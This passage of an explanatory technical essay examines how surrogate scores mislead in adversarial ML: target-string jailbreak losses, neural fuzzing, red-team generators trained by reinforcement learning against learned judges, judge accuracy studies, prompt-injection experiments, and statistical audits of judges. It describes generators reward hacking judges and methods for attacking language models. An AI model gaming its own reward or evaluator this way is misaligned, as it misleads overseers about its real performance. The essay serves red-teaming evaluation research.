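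An attack that stops as soon as it fools the substitute, before the substitute is confident in the wrong label, can make a good substitute look useless. Suppose the wrong label's lead on the target equals its lead on the substitute, m, plus a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. An attack that stops at m = 0.2, just after fooling the substitute, then fools the target 54% of the time, while one that continues to m = 4 fools it 98% of the time.

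More optimisation helps only while the substitute and the target respond alike. Suppose that beyond m = 4 the search begins to exploit quirks of the substitute, and that raising m from 4 to 8 lowers the average lead on the target from 4 to 1. The attack would then fool the target only 69% of the time, even though its score on the substitute kept improving. Overoptimising a reward model produces the same rise and fall in the true objective. A single low transfer rate could result from too little optimisation or too much. Measuring success on the target at several points in the search would show which, and with an image classifier each measurement takes one run.

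### Fixed target strings in attacks on language models

Success is harder to define for a language model, because it depends on the meaning of a whole response. Many attacks avoid the problem by choosing a fixed string that a compliant answer might begin with and searching for a prompt that makes it likely. If the string s consists of the text fragments s₁, s₂, …, s_k, the loss is

L = −Σ ln p(sᵢ | prompt, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to k

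which equals −ln P(s), where P(s) is the probability that the response begins with s. This loss is smooth and needs no judge. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is a poor proxy for attack success.

One of their objections is that a model can begin with the target string and then recover, continuing with a safe answer. A harmful answer can also begin in some other way. The probability that a prompt leads to harm is

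P(harm) = P(s) × P(harm | s) + [1 − P(s)] × P(harm | not s)

and the loss depends only on P(s). Suppose one prompt produces the string 90% of the time, but the model recovers in nine cases out of ten and never gives a harmful answer that starts differently. Its loss is 0.11 and its probability of harm is 9%. Another prompt produces the string only 1% of the time, but 80% of those answers are harmful and so are 30% of all the others. Its loss is 4.6 and its probability of harm is about 31%. The loss prefers the prompt that is less than a third as effective.

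The loss can also distort comparisons between models. Nearly all the target strings in common datasets follow one rigid template, but models differ in how they naturally begin a compliant answer. If two models are equally vulnerable but one is a thousand times less likely to use the template's wording, that model's loss starts 6.9 nats higher. The search then has to reduce the loss further, so the model will look more robust because of its phrasing.

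A defence can exploit the same weakness by accident. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, which trained a model against attacks built around target strings. The model held up relatively well against other attacks aimed at the same strings, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt without relying heavily on the string. The training seems to have taught the model to resist the proxy, producing the target string, more than the attacks it stood for.

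Implementation details add to the uncertainty. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, Beyer and colleagues ran one string-based attack under several reasonable configurations and found ASRs from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, reduced the ASR to 47%. In another experiment on an older Llama model, mishandling an invisible space in the target reduced the ASR by 28%. An evaluator who saw only the lower figure might attribute it to a robust model or a poor loss rather than to the bug.

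Beyer and colleagues want researchers to optimise more directly for successful attacks, but they concede that a fully consistent loss may not be feasible for generative models. Such a loss would have to track the meaning of every response the model might give. Some attack generators use a judge's score as the reward instead, which introduces the judge's errors.

An inconsistent loss can still be useful for ranking candidates, even if it can't establish which ones work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate prompts work and a team has time to check 50 responses carefully. If it chooses the 50 at random, it will find an average of 0.5 working prompts. If the loss places five of the ten in its top 50, the team will find five, ten times as many. The other 45 prompts would fail, but the careful check would prevent them from being counted as successes. This argument applies to finding attacks on one model.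 A failed search would still not be good evidence of safety, and comparisons between models would still be biased.

### Neural networks that guide software fuzzing

Software fuzzing works similarly. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. Bugs are too rare to guide the search, so most fuzzers try to reach as much of the program's code as possible. They count the control-flow edges (jumps between blocks of code) that inputs reach, and keep inputs that reach new edges so they can modify them further. Edge coverage is a proxy for the number of bugs, but the fuzzer measures it directly by running the program.

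*NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) added a neural network as a stand-in for the program being tested. The network learned to predict which edges an input would reach from the input's bytes. To collect training data, they ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for an hour on each program and recorded which edges each input reached, which gave an average of about 2,000 inputs per program. Unlike the program, the network is smooth, so its slope shows which bytes most influence a predicted edge. NEUZZ changes those bytes first, runs the real program on a million altered inputs, keeps any that reach new edges and retrains the network.

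A wrong prediction therefore wastes some runs but cannot add an edge to the results. But the network's training labels include only edges that some input has already reached, so it cannot directly predict how to reach the others. Wu, Yang and colleagues explain in *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing* that the method assumes the bytes with the most influence on a known edge control a branch in the program, and that changing them may make the program take the other side of that branch.

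She and colleagues report an average test accuracy of around 95%, but this was for inputs from the same AFL runs and for known edges. It is weak evidence that the network is accurate on altered inputs or that its slope points to the right bytes. High accuracy can also be easy to achieve. If a typical input reached 5% of the labelled edges, a network that always predicted "not reached" would be 95% accurate and have no useful slope. Retraining corrects some errors, but only inputs that reach new edges join the training data, so the network is not trained on the many altered inputs that were chosen using its slope and reached nothing new.

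She and colleagues report that in the original tests, run on ten real programs over 24 hours, NEUZZ reached three times as many new edges as any other fuzzer they tested. It found 60 bugs in these programs, compared with 29 for AFL, the next best.

Later tests found a much smaller advantage for NEUZZ. In 2022, Wu and colleagues ran it on 28 programs, including nine of the original ten, and averaged five runs for each. NEUZZ reached an average of 22,395 new edges, 10.5% more than AFL's 20,265. By their account, the original paper had claimed 2.7 times AFL's coverage. The advantage varied greatly from program to program.

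Surrogate error is only one possible reason for the difference. Wu and colleagues tested more programs and counted edges in a different way, which they argue matches the fuzzers' actual objective. AFL's coverage of a program called bison is 10,374 by their count and 308 by the original one. They also found that NEUZZ made poor use of its network. Their version, PreFuzz, concentrates on unexplored edges and chooses bytes partly at random, with probabilities based on the slope. It reached 43.1% more edges than NEUZZ on average. Either the slope contained useful information that NEUZZ used poorly, or the changes to the search would have helped without it. Running PreFuzz with randomly shuffled slopes would show which explanation is right.

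MLFuzz, a re-evaluation that appeared at a software engineering conference in 2023, concluded that NEUZZ's original performance claims did not hold. NEUZZ's developers rejected this in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024). They blamed MLFuzz's result on an initialisation bug, a program crash, an error in collecting the training data and a mistake in collecting the results. They also said that MLFuzz trained the network on noisy data without enough cleaning.

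If they are right, the bad training data would have made the network's predictions worse, but that error would come from this particular setup and not from the idea of a neural surrogate. The mistake in collecting the results would have misstated coverage even if every prediction were perfect. In their corrected runs on four programs, NEUZZ was ahead of AFL. Wu and colleagues independently found NEUZZ ahead too, so a moderate advantage over AFL is plausible. The corrected runs do not support the original claim of a threefold advantage, and they did not include AFL++, AFL's more advanced successor.

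## Attack generators trained against a learned judge

A bad prediction wastes some of a fuzzer's time, but running the real program still shows whether an input reached new code. An attack generator trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such check, because the judge that supplies its reward also determines which attacks count as successes.

In each round of training, the generator writes a batch of prompts, the target model answers them and the judge scores each answer, often using the prompt as well. An update then makes the generator more likely to write the prompts whose answers scored above the batch average and less likely to write the others.

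The update uses only the score, which training can raise in two ways. The generator can draw more answers that are really harmful, or more harmless answers that the judge flags by mistake. Suppose the judge always flags 90% of the harmful answers, and training takes one of these two courses:

| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers flagged | All answers flagged | Judge precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
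| Before training | 1% | 5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Training elicits harm | 40% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| Training exploits the judge | 1% | 38.5% | 39% | 2% |

Both runs end with an ASR of 39%, and their reward curves could be identical. Early training also favours exploiting the judge's errors. Before training, 85% of the flagged answers are false positives, so the first updates mostly reinforce prompts whose answers the judge got wrong. If those answers share a feature, such as alarming words in a harmless reply, later batches will contain more of them.

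The generator has less control over the judge than a chatbot has over its reward model, because the target writes the answers that the judge scores. The generator can exploit an error in the judge only if some prompt makes the target produce the kind of text that triggers the error.

### Maximising a score or reaching a threshold

Most early attack generators maximised the judge's score. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that this asks too much of the score. Answers rated 0.96 and 0.83 for toxicity differ too little to matter, and a person might find the lower-rated one worse. Their method therefore treats the score as a requirement and spends the remaining effort on variety. If u is the classifier's probability that an answer is unsafe and V is a reward made up mainly of bonuses for novel prompts, the generator's task is to

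maximise the average of V, subject to the average of u being at least c

where c is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A similar requirement keeps the prompts readable. In training, the generator maximises V + λ(u − c), and the weight λ rises while the average score is below c and falls once it is above. When λ reaches zero, a higher score earns nothing more.

This limits optimisation pressure only if the generator can reach the threshold. In a run that Zhao and colleagues plotted, λ rose quickly to its maximum allowed value at the start. Against a target that rarely gives harmful answers, λ could stay high and push the generator towards the judge's errors much as plain maximisation would. The threshold applies to the average score, so individual answers can still score far above it.

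The generator started from a small instruction-tuned version of GPT-2, which was also the target. Each run produced 512,000 prompts. Plain reinforcement learning reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.885 on the training classifier. The team compared DiveR-CT with curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT), which adds novelty bonuses but still maximises the unsafe score. They did this at three roughly matched levels of training ASR: 0.87 for both, 0.69 for both, and 0.49 against 0.44.

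To test for overoptimisation, Zhao and colleagues re-scored the attacks with a hate-speech classifier not used in training. Plain reinforcement learning had a much lower ASR on this held-out classifier than in training. For the other methods, the ASR fell sharply at the highest level of training ASR, fell less at the middle level, and rose at the lowest. DiveR-CT had a higher held-out ASR than CRT at all three levels.

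The held-out classifier, DaNLP's da-electra-hatespeech-detection, is a poor gold score. Its developers apparently built it for Danish text, judging by the "da" in its name, the standard code for Danish, but the attacks were in English. Its ASR is therefore not a usable estimate of harm. The rise at the lowest level also suggests that the two classifiers flag different amounts of text for reasons unrelated to training, so the gap between them does not measure overoptimisation alone.

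The comparison can still show that a high score on the training classifier did not carry over equally well for every method. CRT and DiveR-CT had almost the same training ASR at the highest level but different held-out ASRs, so their attacks differed in some way that the training ASR did not measure. This is weak evidence that CRT relied more on errors specific to its own classifier. The result for plain reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because that generator kept only a handful of distinct attacks, so its held-out ASR depends on how the Danish classifier happens to score a few nearly identical texts.

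One of the printed examples is more direct evidence of exploitation. Given a prompt generated by plain reinforcement learning, the target repeated a meaningless sentence, and the training classifier rated this answer 99% toxic. One example can't show how common such errors were.

The threshold may not explain all of DiveR-CT's advantage either. The method also changed the novelty bonus to compare each new prompt with the 16 nearest earlier prompts instead of the whole history. Adding this bonus to CRT improved variety, but that test measured only variety and training ASR. Evaluating CRT with the new bonus on an English-language held-out scorer would separate the effects of the two changes.

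The choice of judge also affects which harms a generator can find. When Zhao and colleagues used DiveR-CT to train a generator against Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that covers more topics, the generator found attacks involving cybersecurity that had not appeared in the main experiments.

### Human labels for flagged answers

People's labels are a better gold score than a second classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers from the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal, compared judges with human labels on 100 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The targets were four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. The five attacks made different use of a judge:

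| Attack | What it does | Use of a judge during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the request unchanged, sampling repeatedly | None |
| GCG | Optimises a suffix to make a compliant opening likely | None |
| PAIR | Uses a second language model to revise the prompt | Described inconsistently |
| Best-of-N | Tries up to 10,000 random variations of the request | Selects the output |
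| GCG-REINFORCE | Optimises a suffix to draw outputs that a judge rates harmful | Supplies the reward |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes PAIR as using feedback from a safety judge but later classes it as independent of such feedback. Only GCG-REINFORCE directly optimises a judge's score, and it does so by changing a suffix instead of training a generator. The study therefore tests the kind of judge that a generator would train against, but not a trained generator.

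A judge called StrongREJECT first scored every output from 0 to 1. People labelled only the outputs that scored above 0.5, rating each from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful, which includes partial answers with significant caveats. They labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether an output was harmful.

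The team then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For each pairing of an attack with a target, it selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, 2,746 in all, so that guessing would be right half the time. Many judges did little better than guessing; HarmBench's classifier, for example, was right on 45% of the direct-prompting outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

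Changing the score at which a judge flags an output did not solve the problem. The researchers checked this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A judge that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judges do only slightly better than chance in adversarial evaluations, but this is too broad because the outputs were filtered to those a judge had flagged. Suppose 10,000 outputs include 200 harmful ones, and a judge flags 90% of these and 2% of the rest. It is right on 97.8% of all outputs. If we keep only the outputs it flagged, 180 harmful and 196 harmless, and then balance the two groups, the same judge is right exactly half the time, because it has flagged everything that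 remains. A second judge that tends to flag the same outputs would do about as badly.

The result therefore shows that these four judges could not reliably separate StrongREJECT's real successes from its false ones, but it doesn't show that judges fail to recognise an ordinary refusal. The first problem may matter more for anyone training an attack generator, because training reinforces flagged outputs and a second judge is the cheapest way to screen them.

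Some of the study's figures conflict. It reports a total of 6,642 labels in two places and 6,442 in another; the two batches add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, although 1,437 is 22% of the total. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. The study reports that the number of outputs falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5, so ratings of 3 or more could make up at most 60%.

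If the counts are right, people considered nearly four in five of the flagged outputs harmless, and if the percentages are right, about one in five. Neither figure gives StrongREJECT's precision in normal use, because both depend on the mix of attacks and targets in the labelled data.

### A different ranking after correction

To estimate how many reported successes were real, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack. In their leading example, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N accumulates false positives because it makes so many attempts, even though it isn't trained to produce them.

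The correction removes false positives but not missed successes. With α as the true success rate, precision is TPR × α / ASR, so

ASR × precision = TPR × α

The corrected figure is thus too low unless the judge detects every success. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, both with a true ASR of 0.5, whose measured ASRs were 0.46 and 0.60. The correction would change these to 0.38 and 0.45, which halves the gap between them. The missing TPR cannot be estimated from the human labels, because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed as safe.

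Multiplying by precision can also underestimate success when a request has several flagged outputs. If precision were 20% and the errors were independent, ten flagged outputs would include at least one real success 89% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the judge repeats the same mistake on a request. So Best-of-N's exact place in the corrected ranking is uncertain, but the labels show that a single flag on one of its outputs is weak evidence of success.

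### Flat harm and shared errors

The researchers also followed several attacks through their optimisation steps. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat, and the judges' accuracy did not improve. Optimisation may have achieved nothing, but because of the filter, it may also have produced more harmful answers. Suppose an attack draws 10 flagged answers per 1,000 attempts at the start and 100 at the end, and people rate half of them harmful both times. The average rating would not change, but the number of harmful answers would rise tenfold.

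The researchers acknowledge part of this in the study's appendix. Selecting flagged outputs probably removed most refusals, which would explain why harm was already fairly high at the first step. They see the flat ratings as support for an earlier hypothesis that attacks overcome a model's refusal without making its answers more harmful. The result is not a case of overoptimisation, because the judges' scores did not consistently rise either.

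The audit provides stronger evidence that judges share their mistakes. The researchers set aside one judge at a time and measured its accuracy on the outputs that all the remaining judges had misclassified. Three judges that were right 54%, 59% and 51% of the time overall were right on only 17%, 30% and 23% of these outputs. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

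Agreement between judges was not a reliable sign of accuracy. To measure agreement, the researchers took p, the share of judges that flag an output, and calculated

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, the agreement measure S is 0 for an even split, 0.19 when three agree against one, and 1 when all agree. For several requests, average S was close to 1 although the judges were mostly wrong. Averaging the judges' scores also did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings. An ensemble of such judges would therefore give a generator a steadier reward without removing the errors it could exploit.

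The filter may explain some of these shared false positives. StrongREJECT had already flagged every output, so any judge that responds to similar features would repeat its false positives. Labelling a random sample of unflagged outputs would show whether the judges also miss the same real successes.

The researchers built two benchmarks from these data. JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs that at most one judge classified correctly. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy from 57% (53% according to a figure caption) to 70%. Accuracy on new outputs would probably be lower than 70%, because the team used the same measurements to choose the requests and to calculate the average.

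Even the human labellers assessed only whether the target tried to comply, not whether its answer was correct, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. This definition may satisfy a developer who wants a model to refuse certain requests, but it likely overstates how much dangerous help an attack can obtain.

### Narrower graders as rewards

A general judge rewards any harm it recognises, whether or not the generator was asked to produce it. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave each training example its own goal and grader. The grader is a language model that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text explains how to commit a particular crime. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes".

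The OpenAI team trained generators of about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo. For unsafe answers, it averaged the per-goal grade with the score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier of unsafe content. It compared this design with rewards based on the moderation score alone, using 654 goals held back from training:

| Reward for a successful attack | Success by moderation score | Success by per-goal grader | Variety of attacks |
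|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation score | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Moderation score, with novelty bonuses | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average of both grades | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Average of both, with repeated attempts and a novelty bonus | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with the bonus for novelty of style | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The last three designs also reward prompts for staying close to an example that states the goal. The variety score is higher when the attacks are farther apart in a numerical representation of their meaning.

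The moderation classifier may still have been right in the top row, since the generator may have drawn harmful answers of whatever kind was easiest to obtain, regardless of the assigned goal. But the row does show that an ASR of 0.96 is weak evidence of success on the goals the designers had chosen. A team testing whether a model would help with one particular crime would have learned nothing from this generator.

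The averaged reward still let generators neglect their goals. An answer with a moderation score of 0.96 and a per-goal grade of 0 earns 0.48, while an answer with scores of 0.5 and 0.3 earns only 0.40. Multiplying the two scores would reverse the order, giving rewards of 0 and 0.15. Beutel and colleagues mention this alternative, and they multiply the overall success grade by the terms for similarity, novelty and length so that the generator cannot neglect any of them. However, the product of the moderation score and per-goal grade stays near zero until both rise, and they found that rewards close to zero hurt training.

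A separate experiment tested prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or a tool's output divert a model from the user's request. The per-goal grade was the only measure of success because no general classifier could cover all the goals. Success rose from 2% without training to between 32% and 42% for the trained generators. The same kind of grader supplied both the reward and the evaluation, so some of the increase could come from generators exploiting the grader. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own work and for most automated red teaming, and call it an open problem. They report anecdotal evidence that narrower graders reduce it.

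### Varied rubrics and the evidence against exploitation

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* provides some evidence that varied graders help discourage reward hacking. A large language model wrote a rubric of five yes-or-no questions for each of 15 goals, and the NVIDIA team trained one generator on all 15. A successful attack received a reward of 1, a failed one 0 and a badly formatted one −0.2. The team found no significant examples of reward hacking and suggested that the detailed instructions and varied rubrics had been enough to discourage it.

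In its earlier runs, which had produced such examples, each generator had one goal and took its reward from a single detector in garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The malware detector checked only whether an answer contained code, because whether code is malicious depends heavily on context. The generator learned that a vague request for a script often earned the reward. Since the detector is a fixed rule, this failure came from a badly specified proxy, not from a prediction error. Generators also sometimes repeated an example attack from their instructions.

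Variety in the rubrics could plausibly help because a trick that satisfies one rubric may earn nothing under the other fourteen, and so contribute less to the average reward. However, the NVIDIA team changed the instructions and the number of goals along with the reward. Training a generator on the same 15 goals and setup, but with one generic rubric, would isolate the effect of variety.

The finding of no significant reward hacking also comes from reading examples, without systematic human labels. Reading examples would probably catch a generator that kept making the same vague request. It is less likely to catch answers that look compliant but omit the harmful part, and the team says judging some of these requires a security expert.

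On the 15 training goals, the generator raised the average attack success rate from 34% to 85%, as scored by a larger judge using the same rubrics. On six new goals, scored by garak detectors, the same generator raised it from 21% to 29%, and another trained generator reached 38%. Neither generator had trained against those detectors, so the gain is unlikely to come entirely from errors in the training judge.

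The smaller gain on the new goals does not measure exploitation, because both the goals and the scorer changed. The wording of some goals had drifted so far from what the detector looked for that every generator scored zero on them. The detectors also wrongly counted some answers as successes when the target had refused the exact request but supplied related code, and they missed code in languages such as PowerShell.

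Three passes through the training data gave the best results on the training goals, but performance on some of the new goals peaked earlier. The team suspects overfitting to the training goals. Growing exploitation of the training judge would produce the same pattern, and labelling a sample from each pass would help to tell the two explanations apart.

### When success rates can be compared

The trained generators in these experiments reached attack success rates of 0.885, 0.96 and 0.85, but these rates don't show which generator is best because each team attacked different models and used a different judge. The first rate comes from attacks on a small version of GPT-2, the second from GPT-4 Turbo and the third from newer open models. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of comparison to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.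 Adding more patients would make both survival figures more precise, but it wouldn't make the comparison meaningful.

They argue that a comparison of rates is sound if the quantities being estimated are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the measurements are valid estimates of those quantities. To meet the first condition, a team has to specify what counts as success, which distribution of goals it is testing, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts it gets.

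A shared judge does not guarantee the second condition. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on the outputs of attacks A and B, the expected difference between their ASRs is

ASR_A − ASR_B = (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B)

If the judge has the same error rates on both attacks and flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, the better attack has the higher expected ASR, although the gap is smaller than the true one. Suppose A truly succeeds 40% of the time and B 20%. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, their ASRs are 54% and 42%. If training against this judge raised the FPR on B's outputs to 50%, B's ASR would be 58%, and B would appear to be the better attack.

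Equal error rates are therefore least likely when one of the attacks has optimised the judge's score. Error rates can also differ when no attack has been trained. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely made this error on other models. They also suggest that attacks containing nonsense text may cause more garbled answers, which judges tend to flag. They recommend reporting judge performance separately for each target and attack method, and correcting the attack success rates where the error rates differ substantially.

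The argument applies to measurements, but much red teaming only looks for examples of failure. One answer that people confirm as harmful proves that the target can produce it, however many false positives came before it.

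## Testing whether the surrogate still tracks the true objective

A surrogate can track the true objective in at least four senses, and a test of one says little about the others:

- Correlation: over all outputs, higher surrogate scores tend to go with higher gold scores.
- Ranking at the top: among the outputs with the highest surrogate scores, the better ones score higher than the worse ones.
- Calibration: outputs with a surrogate score of s have an average gold score of s.
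- Agreement about policies: the policy with the higher average surrogate score also has the higher average gold score.

Correlation can be high when the other three fail. Suppose a policy has six possible outputs:

| Output | Surrogate score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| F | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.93. However, the surrogate ranks D, E and F in the reverse of their gold order, and it gives F 1.0 when its gold score is only 0.6. A policy that always produces F scores 0.2 higher on the surrogate than one that always produces D, but 0.2 lower on the gold score. The correlation is high because the surrogate separates the three bad outputs from the three good ones, but that doesn't help rank the good ones once the policy has stopped producing bad ones.

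Best-of-n requires the surrogate to rank the top outputs correctly, while a reported ASR requires it to be calibrated. Deciding whether to continue training involves comparing the current policy with earlier ones, so the surrogate must agree with the true objective about how policies compare. A surrogate can also have good calibration or good ranking without the other. Overestimating every output by the same amount spoils calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas a surrogate that gives all six outputs their average value of 0.45 is calibrated but doesn't rank them at all.

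### When a good predictor misleads

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare treatments. Waiting to see which patients die can take years, so a trial may use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition. A surrogate endpoint is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, gives his main condition as

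λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the hazard, the rate at which patients who have not yet had the outcome experience it at time t. S is the patient's surrogate measurements up to that time, and Z is the treatment group. This condition means that once a doctor knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction. Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the outcome and that any treatment effect on the surrogate produce a corresponding effect on average risk.

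The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case of a surrogate that predicted well but was misleading as a treatment target. Heart attack survivors with frequent premature ventricular contractions, a kind of extra heartbeat, are more likely to die. Between 1986 and 1989, the trial tested over 1,700 patients in 27 centres to see whether suppressing these beats with certain antiarrhythmic drugs would save lives. The drugs increased mortality, and doctors now avoid them after a heart attack or use them with extreme caution.

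An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose half of untreated patients have frequent extra beats. Of these, 10% die, compared with 4% of the others, so overall mortality is 7%. A drug cuts the share with frequent extra beats to 10%. Anyone relying on the surrogate would predict that mortality falls to 4.6%. But if the drug also adds five percentage points of risk in some other way, 15% of treated patients with frequent extra beats die, as do 9% of those without, and overall mortality rises to 9.6%. Extra beats still predict death in both the treated and untreated groups. Prentice's condition fails because a treated patient without frequent extra beats is more likely to die than an untreated patient without them.

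For a surrogate reward, optimisation takes the place of the treatment. If G is the gold score and S the surrogate score, the corresponding condition is

E[G | S = s, optimised policy] = E[G | S = s, starting policy]

To test whether the surrogate still tracks the true objective, a team can take outputs with similar surrogate scores from the starting and optimised policies and label them against the true objective. If the optimised policy's outputs are worse at the same score, training has found ways to reach that score which the starting policy seldom used. If the starting policy rarely scores high enough for a comparison, the team can use best-of-n, sampling many outputs from it and keeping those with the highest scores.

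Best-of-n always meets this condition when the candidates are independent draws from one source. It selects on the score alone, so a winner that scores s has the same true reward, on average, as any other candidate that scores s. The true reward can still fall as n grows if its average drops at high values of s. That would break Prentice's requirement about corresponding effects, so a team needs to check that requirement as well as this condition.

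*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main condition "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A surrogate can miss part of a treatment's effect and still identify the better treatment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* says Prentice's criteria are conceptually important but of limited practical use.

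*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists the four conditions as they are usually applied. The last requires that the treatment's effect on the clinical outcome is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. In a small trial, a surrogate can meet this condition only because there is too little data to detect the remaining effect. A team checking a surrogate reward should therefore estimate the size of the gap between the two policies, with a margin of error, instead of testing only whether the gap is significant.

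An alternative approach, principal stratification, compares what would happen to the same patients under each treatment. Developers can make this comparison directly by running the old and new policies on the same goals, whereas doctors can't observe the same patient under both treatments.

### How to audit a judge

An attack team can check a judge with a few hundred human labels per training stage:

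1. Write down what counts as a success before anyone looks at the outputs.
2. Save copies of the attack generator at several stages, including one from before training, and run each copy on the same goals to produce fresh attacks.
3. Run the judge on all the target's answers and separate the flagged ones from the rest.
4. Draw a random sample from each group.
5. Mix the samples and hide the judge's verdicts and the training stage from the labellers. Have two people label at least some of the answers, to measure how often they disagree.
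6. Multiply the share of real successes in each group by that group's share of all attacks, and add the results.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 attacks and the judge flags 400. The team audits 100 answers from each group and finds 60 real successes among the flagged answers and 5 among the others. The estimated success rate is

0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.24 + 0.03 = 27%

and the judge's 40% is therefore too high. The variance of the estimate is the sum of (group share)² × p(1 − p) / (number audited), where p is the share of real successes in the audited sample. This gives a standard error of

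√(0.4² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.6² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 0.0236

and a 95% margin of 1.96 times as much, or about ±4.6 points. Labelling 200 answers chosen at random from all 1,000 would give about ±6.2 points. Sampling the two groups separately does better because the judge has already sorted the answers into one group where successes are common and another where they are rare.

Without the unflagged sample, the estimate would be 24% and, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, nobody would know how many successes the judge had missed. This sample is easy to skip because it contains so few successes. In the example, the judge caught 24 of every 27 real successes, a true positive rate of 89%, and flagged 16 of every 73 failures, a false positive rate of 22%.

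Finding no successes in a sample of unflagged answers is weaker evidence when successes are rare. If a team checks 100 unflagged answers and finds no successes, as many as 3% of all unflagged answers could still be successes. If the judge flagged only 100 of 10,000 attacks, there could be almost 300 missed successes, three times the number of flags. The team would need a much larger unflagged sample, or one that draws more heavily on answers just below the judge's threshold and is weighted to correct for this.

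Repeating the audit later in training shows whether the judge is drifting. Suppose it produces these results:

| | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Real successes among audited flags | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Real successes among audited non-flags | 5 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Estimated success rate | 27.0% ± 4.6 | 22.6% ± 5.8 |

The ASR rose by 20 points, while the estimated true success rate fell by 4.4 points (±7.4). That margin is too wide to establish overoptimisation, but the audit does show that the true rate rose by at most about three points and that judge precision fell from 60% to 35%. An audit can therefore show that the surrogate has stopped tracking the true objective well before it can show a fall in the true objective.

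These margins hold only if the attacks are independent. If 1,000 attacks cover only 20 goals and the judge makes the same mistake on every attack that shares a goal, the real uncertainty is larger. Calculating the margin from the variation between goals, rather than between individual attacks, would account for this.

### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

We can also read the 27% as a correction to the judge's figure. The labels suggest that the judge wrongly flagged 16% of all attacks and missed 3%, so its ASR was 13 points too high, and 40 − 13 = 27. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea into a general method for averages, medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For an average, with n labelled outputs and N unlabelled ones, their estimate is

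(average prediction on the N outputs) − (average of prediction minus label on the n outputs)

They call the second term the rectifier. If the errors of the predictions have variance σ_e² and the predictions themselves have variance σ_f², the 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(σ_e²/n + σ_f²/N)

The method makes no assumption about how accurate the predictor is, because a biased predictor shifts both terms equally and the bias cancels. But a poor predictor can widen the margin. In the early-stage example, σ_e² is 0.173 and σ_f² is 0.24. If the team had labelled a random 200 of the 1,000 attacks and had only the judge's verdict for the other 800, the margin would have been ±6.7 points, compared with ±6.2 from the labels alone.

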